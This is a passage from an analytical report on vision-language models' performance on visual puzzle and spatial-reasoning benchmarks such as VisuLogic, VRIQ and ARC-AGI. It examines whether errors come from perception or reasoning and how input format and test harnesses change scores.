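The raw scores make VisuLogic look far from solved, but people find it difficult too. A fairer comparison is the share of the distance from guessing to the human score that a model has covered:

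share = (model − guessing) / (people − guessing).

On PuzzleVQA, GPT-4V covered 30% of the distance to human performance, o3 88% and Gemini 3 Pro 92%. On VisualPuzzles, GPT-4o covered 33%, o3 58% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%. On VisuLogic, GPT-4o covered only 5%, o3 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%. Models therefore nearly matched people on PuzzleVQA's simple generated patterns by 2025, while most of the progress on VisuLogic came later.

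Scores have not risen steadily. GPT-5.2 scored 67.3% on PuzzleVQA and 54.6% on AlgoPuzzleVQA, lower than the older o3 on both, but o3 was run at a high reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference.

The newest frontier models in the compilation are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each since released a new generation, so the table probably understates what the best models can now do.

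### Where models still lag

The overall scores hide large differences between categories. On VisualPuzzles, with all scores in percent:

| Solver | Deductive | Algorithmic | Analogical | Spatial | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 49.2 | 58.3 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| o4-mini | 75.5 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 38.8 |
| People (median) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 |

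DeepSeek's model scores slightly above the median person on deductive puzzles but 42 points below on spatial ones. Its inductive score is even lower, but people also struggle with inductive puzzles. The annotators rated 127 of the 209 inductive puzzles as hard, compared with 9 of the 286 spatial ones. The low inductive scores therefore mostly reflect difficult puzzles, while the spatial gap suggests a weakness that people don't share.

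The format of the answers probably doesn't explain this. Most deductive puzzles have choices in words and almost all the inductive ones have pictures, but every analogical puzzle also has pictures, and models do fairly well on those.

The results on VisuLogic are similar. People do best on its position puzzles, which involve shifts, rotations and reflections. They get 71.1% of these right and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets 38.2%, the widest gap in any category. On the puzzles with letters and symbols, people and the model both get about 44%.

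On AlgoPuzzleVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 93% on seven of the 18 puzzle families, including clocks, calendars and board tiling. It scored 49% on mazes and 43% on Colour Hue. In Colour Hue, the solver compares two grids of coloured tiles and finds the smallest number of swaps that turns one into the other, so misreading a single tile can change the answer.

On map-colouring puzzles, o3 got 5% right and o4-mini 3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing and the 34% that GPT-4V got. A model that was merely bad at these puzzles would score near 25%, so something else must have gone wrong. The two models may have calculated a number that was not among the four choices and not picked any of them.

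Models also score relatively low on PuzzleVQA's single-concept shape puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77%, o3 74%, and o4-mini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 70.5% each, although most of these models score above 90% on numbers and colours. The shape category has only two templates, so one ambiguous template could be lowering all four scores.

### Floor plans from photographs

Two tests from 2026 examine spatial and visual reasoning outside puzzles. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. As with the cube, the solver has to work out an arrangement that no single picture shows.

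Half the score depends on which rooms connect. If P is the set of connections in the plan and T the set in the real apartment, this part is the Jaccard similarity,

J = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|,

which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the hall really leads to the kitchen, the bedroom and the bathroom, and the kitchen leads to the living room. A plan that gets everything right except that it reaches the bathroom through the bedroom has three connections in common with the truth, out of five in total, so J is 0.6. The other half of the score covers the number of doors per room, the number of rooms and similar measures. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

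The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 0.586, the same as people. When the test came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with a score of 0.362.

The tie is less exact than it appears because people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments. The scoring is also lenient on spatial reasoning. It ignores reflection, so a mirror image of the real plan counts as correct, whereas the whole difficulty of the cube puzzle was rejecting a mirror image. None of the listed measures checks room sizes either. The result still shows that a model can combine many photographs into a mostly coherent layout about as well as people can.

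### What people infer at a glance

Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI, and another company, Elorian, built a test with a very different result. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about 288 images and 234 silent videos. The answers depend on things the images and videos imply but don't show. For example, the solver has to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or work out why someone has stopped running after a bus. In one question, which is close to a matrix puzzle, the solver works out the hidden label on a beaker from the progression of labels on its neighbours.

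They rejected questions that a sharper close-up would answer, since those would only test eyesight, and questions that needed calculation or special training. Reviewers also had to approve each question unanimously in three rounds, and 15% of the 3,466 questions were kept.

Models reply in their own words instead of picking from answer choices, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks that each reply meets every condition on a list. This leaves little room for guessing, and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the images.

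With them it scored 53.6%, the highest of the 25 models in the paper, while people scored 93.1%. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard, with 55.4%. Both scores have a margin of error of about four points, so the two models are effectively tied.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that three leading models got wrong on all three attempts. In one, the solver sees a photograph of a long library shelf and has to say whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the models answered that there was too little space. In another, the solver sees a painting of a traveller with two dogs and has to say which side of the frame the traveller came from. The correct answer is the bottom edge, but the models chose the lower-left side. This is a much smaller mistake than the first, but both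 count as failures.

The leading models also have quite different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but only 22% to Claude's 59% on questions about whether someone or something could physically reach a place. These smaller categories average only a few dozen questions each, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

Seven rows from the two tests help to explain why they seem to disagree:

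| Solver | Blueprint-Bench 2 | Humanity's Sixth Sense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.304 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.336 | 30.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 | 55.4 |
| People | 0.586 | 93.1 |

Newer models do much better on both tests, and models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The tests differ most in how well people do on them. Turning 20 photographs into a floor plan is slow, fiddly work that people often get wrong. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, kept only questions whose answers their reviewers all agreed on, which made a high human score likely.

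## Telling errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

A wrong answer to a matrix puzzle rarely shows what went wrong. In the circle puzzle from the first section, a model that chooses three black circles instead of three grey ones may have missed the colour rule. Or it may have misread the two black circles in the bottom row as grey, applied the rule correctly, and concluded that black was the missing colour.

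An accuracy figure has the same problem. Suppose a model reads a puzzle correctly with probability s, reasons correctly about what it has read with probability r, and otherwise guesses among eight choices. If the two are independent, its accuracy is

s r + (1 − s r) / 8.

On puzzles with eight answer choices, a model that reads half the puzzles correctly and reasons correctly on 90% of those would score about 52% if it guessed at random on the rest. A model that reads 90% correctly and reasons correctly on half of those would get the same score. To tell such models apart, researchers give them extra help, ask them extra questions, or examine their internal computations as they answer.

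### Describing each picture before looking for the rule

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that poor vision explains most low scores on puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). AI companies often cite ARC as a test of fluid reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. People find this easy with pictures but much harder when the same grids are printed as rows of numbers, so the puzzles may favour human eyesight.

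To test this, they split the task into two stages. First, a VLM describes each picture without seeing the others, so it can't compare them. Then a model gets the pictures again, with the descriptions added, and looks for the rule. The scores are in percent:

| Puzzles | Describer | Solver | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
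| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 82.5 |

(Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. Bongard-LOGO is the set of drawn shape concepts, and ACRE the set about a machine that lights up.)

In the last row, LLaVA-1.5 solved 34.5% of the ACRE problems with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o solved 93% from the pictures alone. With good descriptions, a weak model could work out which objects turn on the machine almost as well as a much stronger one.

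Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles (50 each for Mini-ARC and ACRE, 100 for Bongard-LOGO) and sorted the errors by hand. They distinguished four steps: seeing the examples, inferring the rule, seeing the test picture and applying the rule. Each error counted against the earliest step that went wrong. Here are the numbers of errors, with the two steps of each kind combined and each model using its own descriptions:

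| Puzzles | Perception, pictures only | Reasoning, pictures only | Perception, with descriptions | Reasoning, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| Total | 103 | 17 | 62 | 34 |

With pictures only, 86% of the errors were in perception. Adding descriptions removed 41 perception errors, but the number of reasoning errors doubled. On some puzzles, then, the model perceived the picture better but still failed at the reasoning. Counting only the earliest error misses such failures, because a misread picture counts as a perception error even if the model would also have missed the rule. When GPT-4o described the ACRE scenes for LLaVA-1.5, all nine remaining errors in the sample were in reasoning.

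### Does a description change only what the model sees?

Wang and colleagues argue that the descriptions leave the rule just as hard to find, so any gain must come solely from better perception. This claim is too strong, because the concept in Bongard-LOGO is often a property of a single picture, such as "symmetric" or "convex". Describing the pictures one at a time prevents comparisons, but a description can still name the concept. If the descriptions of all the pictures on one side include the word "symmetric", the solver only has to notice the repeated word.

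Something similar can happen in ACRE. Two pictures of a grey cube differ in position and lighting, and calling both objects "grey cube" already treats them as the same kind of thing. The describer also had instructions to attend to what people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which narrows what the rule could be about. One could call this perception or the first step of abstraction.

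The descriptions also give the model more text to work with before it answers, and writing things out can help by itself. The study has no control condition in which the model writes just as much without describing each picture separately. This objection is serious for the gains of 11 to 13 points that models made with their own descriptions, but much weaker for the swap in ACRE. LLaVA-1.5 had descriptions in both cases, and replacing its own with GPT-4o's added another 48 points. Most of that gain must come from how accurate or well chosen the descriptions were.

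Both models were already old when Wang and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2026, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Törtei and colleagues also report that VLMs reason well about the puzzles in VisRes Bench when given symbolic descriptions, but badly when given images. Changing the image resolution didn't close the gap. They conclude that the models have trouble turning pictures into symbols rather than trouble with logic.

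*Lost in Perception* (2026) extends the method to physics and geometry problems. Models answer each problem under five conditions: with no image, with the image, with their own caption, with a caption they wrote after reading the question, and with a correct caption. The paper calls the difference in scores between the image and correct-caption conditions the total perception burden. The no-image condition is useful because a correct answer is little evidence of vision if the model can reach it without the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 44% of the physics problems in PhysUniBench right without any image.

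### Abstract and natural puzzles in VRIQ

*VRIQ*, from the University of Southern California, introduces a benchmark for diagnosing errors. The benchmark now has 1,391 puzzles, 788 abstract and 603 with natural images, in five categories: completing a sequence, completing a matrix, finding the odd one out, rotating a figure and visualising a solid. Some of the abstract puzzles come from public aptitude and civil-service tests, which the researchers altered to make memorised answers less useful.

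The natural puzzles require the same kinds of reasoning about everyday things. One shows a frog's egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the correct choice is an adult frog rather than a fish or a lizard. Solving it takes some knowledge of biology, so the two versions differ in more than appearance.

The table gives the percentage scores of the newest models the team tested, with the abstract score before the natural one. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at high reasoning effort.

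| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 25.6 / 70.0 | 27.8 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 85.0 |
| Matrices | 60.3 / 89.7 | 46.1 / 86.3 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| Odd one out | 30.2 / 96.0 | 60.4 / 89.9 | 65.1 / 79.9 |
| Rotation | 55.1 / 80.4 | 76.8 / 74.2 | 84.8 / 35.1 |
| Solids | 35.2 / 55.0 | 23.8 / 50.5 | 44.8 / 55.0 |
| Average | 41.3 / 78.2 | 47.0 / 76.6 | 70.9 / 67.0 |

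People average 90.3% on the abstract puzzles. Gemini and Claude do much better with natural images than with abstract ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly worse, entirely because of the rotation puzzles. It gets 84.8% of the abstract rotations but only 35.1% of the natural ones, close to the 33% expected from guessing. It gets exactly the same two scores at medium effort, which suggests a systematic problem, perhaps a misunderstanding of the question.

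Elsewhere, going from medium to high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on abstract sequences from 64.7% to 79.7%, and on odd-one-out puzzles from 51.9% to 65.1%. The pictures were the same, so these gains suggest that some of the errors at medium effort were errors of reasoning, although a longer answer also gives the model more chance to correct a misreading. But the matrix score fell from 85.1% to 80.1%, and the score on solids fell by about as much.

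### Why the first version blamed reasoning for only 1% of failures

The first version of VRIQ, from February 2026, had 1,500 puzzles and used test questions called probes to find the cause of each failure. A perception probe asks about one visible fact, such as the number of red circles. A reasoning probe gives the relevant facts and the rule in words, without a picture (for instance, that each element turns 45 degrees clockwise), and asks what should come next.

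When a model failed a puzzle, the team classified the failure by its answers to the probes. The shares are averages for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small versions of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Type of failure | Perception probes | Reasoning probe | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | At least one wrong | Right | 55.8% |
| Reasoning only | All right | Wrong | 1.1% |
| Both | At least one wrong | Wrong | 43.1% |

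The team concluded that the models face "an almost entirely perceptual bottleneck". The sample was small. The published percentages are consistent with about 55 failures per model, so the 1.1% is probably three failures out of 275.

A bigger problem is that the method left almost no room for any other result. To count as a failure of reasoning alone, a failure had to come with correct answers to every perception probe. These models got 74% of the probes about counting wrong, 60% of those about shape, 58% of those about position and 31% of those about colour. If a puzzle had one probe of each kind, and the answers were independent, a model would get all four right with probability

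0.26 × 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.69 ≈ 0.03.

Only about 3% of the model's failures could then count as reasoning errors alone, however badly it reasoned. The true figure depends on how many probes each puzzle had and how strongly errors on the probes were correlated, but the method clearly undercounts such failures.

The reasoning probes were also easier than the puzzles' own reasoning, because they supplied the rule, and most of the reasoning in a matrix puzzle is finding the rule. Even so, the model got the reasoning probe wrong in 44% of failures. These probes had no picture, so the wrong answers can't have come from misreading one, though the team suggested they probably did when both kinds of probe failed. A fairer reading is that perception was at fault in nearly every failure and reasoning in almost half.

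### Describing and solving in one reply

The revised version of *VRIQ* replaces the probes with DiagVRIQ, a set of 209 puzzles (98 matrices, 60 sequences and 51 odd-one-out puzzles). The model describes the picture, reasons and answers in a single reply. GPT-5.2 then checks the description of the objects, panels and answer choices against the picture and a human-verified reference description, which mentions neither the rule nor the answer.

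Let D stand for a correct description. The model's accuracy is then

P(right) = P(D) × P(right | D) + P(not D) × P(right | not D).

GPT-5.6 Sol described 177 of the 209 puzzles correctly. It solved 156 of those 177, and 28 of the other 32:

177/209 × 156/177 + 32/209 × 28/32 = 184/209 ≈ 88.0%.

It therefore made 25 errors, 21 of them after a correct description and four after a faulty one. The same calculation for all five models, in percent:

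| Model | Accuracy | Correct descriptions | Wrong answers among correctly described puzzles | Errors that follow a correct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 26.8 | 12.0 | 48.0 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 30.8 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 9.3 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 8.9 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 11.9 | 84 |

The three strongest models got 9% to 12% of correctly described puzzles wrong. The 1% from February was a share of failures, so it is more comparable to the figures in the last column, which range from 8% to 84%.

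Newer models explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4o was in both tests and the share of its failures attributed to reasoning alone still rose from 3.6% to 56%. In the new test, the model has to find the rule itself, so there is more reasoning to get wrong. The new test also has a looser standard for perception. Its judge accepts a description with small omissions, whereas one wrong probe in the earlier test was enough to attribute a failure to perception.

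The puzzles in DiagVRIQ also differ from those in the full benchmark and seem to be much easier. GPT-4o solved 87.8% of the matrices in DiagVRIQ, but only 29.8% of the abstract matrices and 62.3% of the natural ones in the full benchmark.

Under the looser standard, the judge is told not to consider whether a description contains enough information to solve the puzzle, so "a tilted arrow" could count as correct even if the rule depends on the exact angle. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors may therefore still be perception errors.

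Faulty descriptions are hard to interpret too, at least those from the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 87.5% of the puzzles it described badly and 88.1% of those it described well. Claude Opus 5 was right on 90% and 91%, respectively. If these descriptions reflected the information the models used, a faulty one should have lowered accuracy. It clearly did for the older models. GPT-4o solved only two of the 16 puzzles it described badly, and LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved about 23% of theirs, no better than guessing.

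The newest models may have looked at the picture again while reasoning, or made mistakes that didn't affect the answer. The judge was also sometimes wrong. People disagreed with it on 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions, which is a lot given that it marked only 32 as faulty. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first on 97.4% of all descriptions, while people agreed with the first on 92.8%, so the two AI judges may make some of the same mistakes.

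The team also gave models the checked description along with the picture. In the published examples, LLaVA-1.6 had misdescribed the puzzle but switched to the right answer once it had the description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already identified everything correctly and kept applying the wrong rule.

### What o3 did with image tools

If perception is the bottleneck, tools for inspecting the picture ought to help. In the February version, the *VRIQ* team let OpenAI's o3 crop, enlarge and rotate the image and run Python code. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which had no tools, on the abstract puzzles:

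| Category | GPT-4o (%) | o3 with tools (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 32.0 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| Odd one out | 30.5 | 52.5 | 22.0 |
| Sequences | 28.5 | 48.5 | 20.0 |
| Matrices | 29.5 | 47.0 | 17.5 |
| Solids | 31.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |

The difference between o3 and GPT-4o is largest for rotation, where a tool can turn the picture for the model, and smallest for solids, where turning a flat picture doesn't show the object from another side. This fits the idea that the tools mattered. But o3 is also trained to reason at length before answering and GPT-4o is not, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the tools.

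The records of o3's tool use show how errors of seeing and errors of reasoning mix. In a puzzle with a turning compass, o3 cropped the three compasses, rotated the image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, compared the result with the choices, and answered correctly.

In a sequence of log piles, the model counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs. It then made a reasoning error by ignoring its own count of the second pile, calling the sequence the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and concluding that the next pile should have eight logs. It also made a perception error, miscounting the logs in the answer choices, where some logs were partly hidden, and chose the wrong answer.

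The third case is a matrix of black and white circles. Over almost six minutes, o3 cropped the image 13 times and ran a circle-detection program eight times with different settings. It still miscounted the circles in several cells. It also missed the rule that a circle that is black in both of the first two columns disappears in the third. More accurate counts might have led it to the rule, but we can't tell from the record.

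### Matching objects or relations

A model's written answer may not reflect what it saw, as the faulty descriptions in DiagVRIQ show. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, therefore also examined what happens inside VLMs. They used a task from developmental psychology in which the model is shown two sample pictures and told that both are, say, an "XXX". It must then choose which of two further pictures is also an XXX.

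Suppose each sample has three shapes in the order small, large, small. One option, the relational match, has three green squares in the same order of sizes. The other, the object match, reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong. Young children tend to choose the object match, while adults tend to choose the relational one.

Each picture in the standard version has two patterns, one of colours and one of sizes. With three objects, each pattern is AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB or ABC, which gives 25 possible relations. The full set has 729 trials, and each model received every trial twice, once with the options in each order, so a bias towards answering "A" would cancel out.

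GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match every time. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when told to think step by step. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 43% and almost 100%. The pictures were the same in both conditions, so poor vision can't fully explain why these smaller models favored the object match when they answered directly.

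To see how a model reaches its choice, Minegishi and colleagues measured how similar its internal representations of the four pictures were at every layer. They then correlated these similarities with two ideal patterns, one in which the samples resemble the relational match and one in which they resemble the object match. In Qwen3.5-9B, similarity followed the objects in the early layers and switched to following the relation about 30% of the way through. In the 4B version, the switch came at about 45%. The smallest version never switched, and its choices were no better than chance.

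These are only correlations, so the team also intervened. They searched Gemma 4 26B for the attention heads (small components that pass information from one part of the input to another) with the most influence on the relational choice, and then switched them off. The table shows how often the model chose the relational match, in percent:

| Heads switched off | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
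| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The strongest one | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| The three strongest | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Without the three heads, the model's direct answers fell to chance, but reasoning in words fully restored its score. The model can evidently also find the relation through language. This supports the objection to the two-stage test, because putting a picture into words can correct the visual facts and may also let the model find the relation in a different way. The evidence comes from one model, with 60 answers per condition, on a task that is trivial for the intact model, but it shows that the effect is possible.

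The same heads seem to matter for harder puzzles. When two Gemma models attempted ARC puzzles shown as pictures, switching off the three strongest relational heads lowered accuracy more than switching off three random ones.

Another experiment, which added small random changes to the colour and size of each object, shows how closely seeing objects and relating them depend on each other. Under the strongest changes, the share of relational choices made by Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, fell from about 75% to 50%. In a follow-up that changed only the sizes, and kept every object recognisably small, medium or large, the model's late layers also became less sensitive to the relation. Small visual changes can therefore weaken the model's grasp of a relation even when the correct description of the picture stays the same.

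### Is perception the main limit?

Lymperaiou, Karampinis and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Matching?*, surveyed research on VLMs and visual puzzles up to January 2026 and found evidence of both kinds of error. Small misreadings often lead to errors in all the later steps. But models also fail to find the rule after perceiving the picture correctly, and they write fluent explanations that don't match the picture. In PuzzleVQA, models usually reached the answer once they had both the visual facts and the rule, so the weak point in their reasoning was finding the rule.

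The survey concludes that the models' apparent reasoning is mostly successful pattern matching. Much of its evidence is that accuracy drops when irrelevant details change. This shows that the models' methods are fragile, but failures can't establish how a model got its right answers. Minegishi and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In their test, the relational match has a shape that neither sample uses and, where possible, new colours and sizes, so a model that matched surface features would choose the other picture, which the strongest models never did. They might still be recognising a familiar ABA pattern, which could also be called pattern matching, but they would be matching a relation rather than surface features.

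Some errors fit neither category well. Someone folding the cube from the previous section can see every symbol clearly, know that opposite sides never appear together, and still choose the mirror image. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute more than 80% of errors in logical puzzles to mistakes of this kind, in reasoning about visual information. They broke problems into smaller questions, some about the picture (such as spotting a visual pattern) and some purely about words or numbers. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, and scores on those questions were also better predictors of success on the whole problem.

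They also tracked how often models reconsidered the picture while reasoning, using phrases such as "Let me double-check the image". These rechecks became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on, while models questioned their own arguments most often around the middle. Writing out the reasoning raised mathematics scores by 6.1 points on average but lowered object-counting scores by 4.8. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may check the picture more.

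The two positions are compatible. Perception can be the main limit on scores even if models would still make some reasoning errors once they saw better. In ACRE, better descriptions more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's score, and the remaining errors in the sample were all in reasoning. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), which introduces the VisReason benchmark, also attributes about 90% of mistakes to perception and reasoning together. Most of the reasoning mistakes were wrong rules or invented inferences, not slips in calculation.

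There is strong evidence that perception was the larger problem for the models of 2024 and for small open models. For the strongest models of 2026, the evidence points to reasoning instead, since 37 of the 44 errors that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made on DiagVRIQ came after a correct description. But 44 errors is a small sample, and these models nearly always solve the DiagVRIQ puzzles. DiagVRIQ also has no puzzles about solids, the category where both models did worst on the abstract puzzles and where seeing and reasoning are hardest to separate.

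## How input format, tools and test set-up change the score

Giving a model a puzzle as exact text instead of a picture removes perception errors. Testers do this with ARC-AGI, the full-size version of the coloured-grid puzzles in Mini-ARC. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the tests and a yearly competition. The newest version of ARC-AGI has also led to disagreement about how much a model should be allowed to remember during a test.

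### A grid task with no answer choices

As in Mini-ARC, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three, and applies it to a new input. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that a grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible values per cell, and that the solver gets two attempts. Here is a small task of this kind, where 0 is an empty cell and the other numbers are colours:

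| | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 0 |
| Middle row | 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 5 3 0 | 2 0 0 | 2 0 4 | 6 8 0 |

Both examples fit the rule that cells fall until something stops them. Moving every coloured cell to the bottom row would explain example 1, but not example 2, where the upper 2 stays where it is, on top of another 2. In the test grid, the 7 therefore falls one place and lands on the 8. The output has 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 7 0 in the middle and 6 8 0 at the bottom.

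ARC-AGI tasks have no answer choices from which a model could infer the answer, and a grid of nine cells can be filled in a billion ways, so a random guess will almost certainly be wrong. People wrote every task by hand, each with its own rule. Some of these rules, such as objects falling, do not appear in PGM or RAVEN.

Version 2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A task takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 in version 1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

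### Learning a game by playing it

Version 3 came out in March 2026 and replaces the examples with games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In a sample game from ARC Prize's documentation, coloured blocks appear and the solver must click on them all to remove them. A solver might click on an empty cell and see nothing happen, then click on a block, see it vanish, and guess that the goal is to clear the grid.

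The score depends on how many actions the solver needs. For a level that people complete in h actions (the human baseline) and the solver completes in a actions, it is

S = min(1.15, h / a)².

A solver that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for each game is capped at 100%.

Only actions in the game affect the score. Reasoning and tool calls don't, so a model that can write its own copy of the game in code can try thousands of moves there without losing points.

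### Numbers instead of pictures

People see these grids as coloured squares on a screen, but models in ARC Prize's own tests receive them as numbers. According to ARC Prize's *game schema*, each frame of a version 3 game arrives as JSON, a text format for data, with every cell a whole number from 0 to 15. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also describes the frames as text. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the tasks in versions 1 and 2 as two-dimensional arrays of integers. ARC Prize's testing policy doesn't require models to accept images.

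When a model receives ARC-AGI grids as numbers, a high score is good evidence that it can find and apply new rules, but almost no evidence about its vision. Such a model is more like FAIRAVEN, which used hand-coded descriptions, than like a VLM looking at a matrix, although it still has to notice that a group of equal numbers forms a square or a line.

Whether a model receives a grid as an image or as text could make a large difference. If a 64-by-64 grid filled the 896-pixel image that Gemma 3's encoder takes in, each cell would cover exactly one patch, and the encoder would then average 16 cells into each visual token. Text keeps every cell's exact value, but it runs in a single line, so the cell directly below another comes 64 numbers later, and the cells of a vertical bar are no longer next to each other.

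ARC Prize wanted the test to be hard because of reasoning rather than perception, so it is hardly a fault that the test measures little about vision. Outside teams can also use pictures. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning agent from Tufa Labs that chooses between several representations of the board. The team credited its gains to better base models and their ability to handle images as well as text.

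### Scores on the three versions

In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on version 2. When version 3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on it. The table shows selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, in percent:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
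| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

Versions 1 and 2 no longer separate the best models. Version 3 went from nearly unsolved to solved in about six months. OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 99.95% between July and September. Much of that jump came from a better model, and a large part from a change in the test set-up.

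### The same model with a better memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two test set-ups, or harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes, which carry over from one move to the next. The "provider adapter" uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning available between moves and condense the conversation when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

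| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of US dollars) | Adapter cost (thousands of US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything regardless of reasoning effort, and it cost less to run. In the standard set-up, its score depended heavily on reasoning effort, presumably because it had to work out much of the game again at every move.

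In the last row, the adapter added more than 60 points even though reasoning effort was set to "none", which should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the long game history probably explains most of that gap, so preserved reasoning can't be the only cause.

Other companies' models show similar gaps. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores in this table:

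| Model | Standard (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

(The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's main list, which doesn't name the set-up. It is presumably an adapter score, as the list's figures for the other two models are.)

The ranking changes with the set-up. In the standard set-up, Claude leads the second-place model by 11 points and Gemini by 31, but with the adapter all three models score within three points of each other.

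### The argument over which set-up is fair

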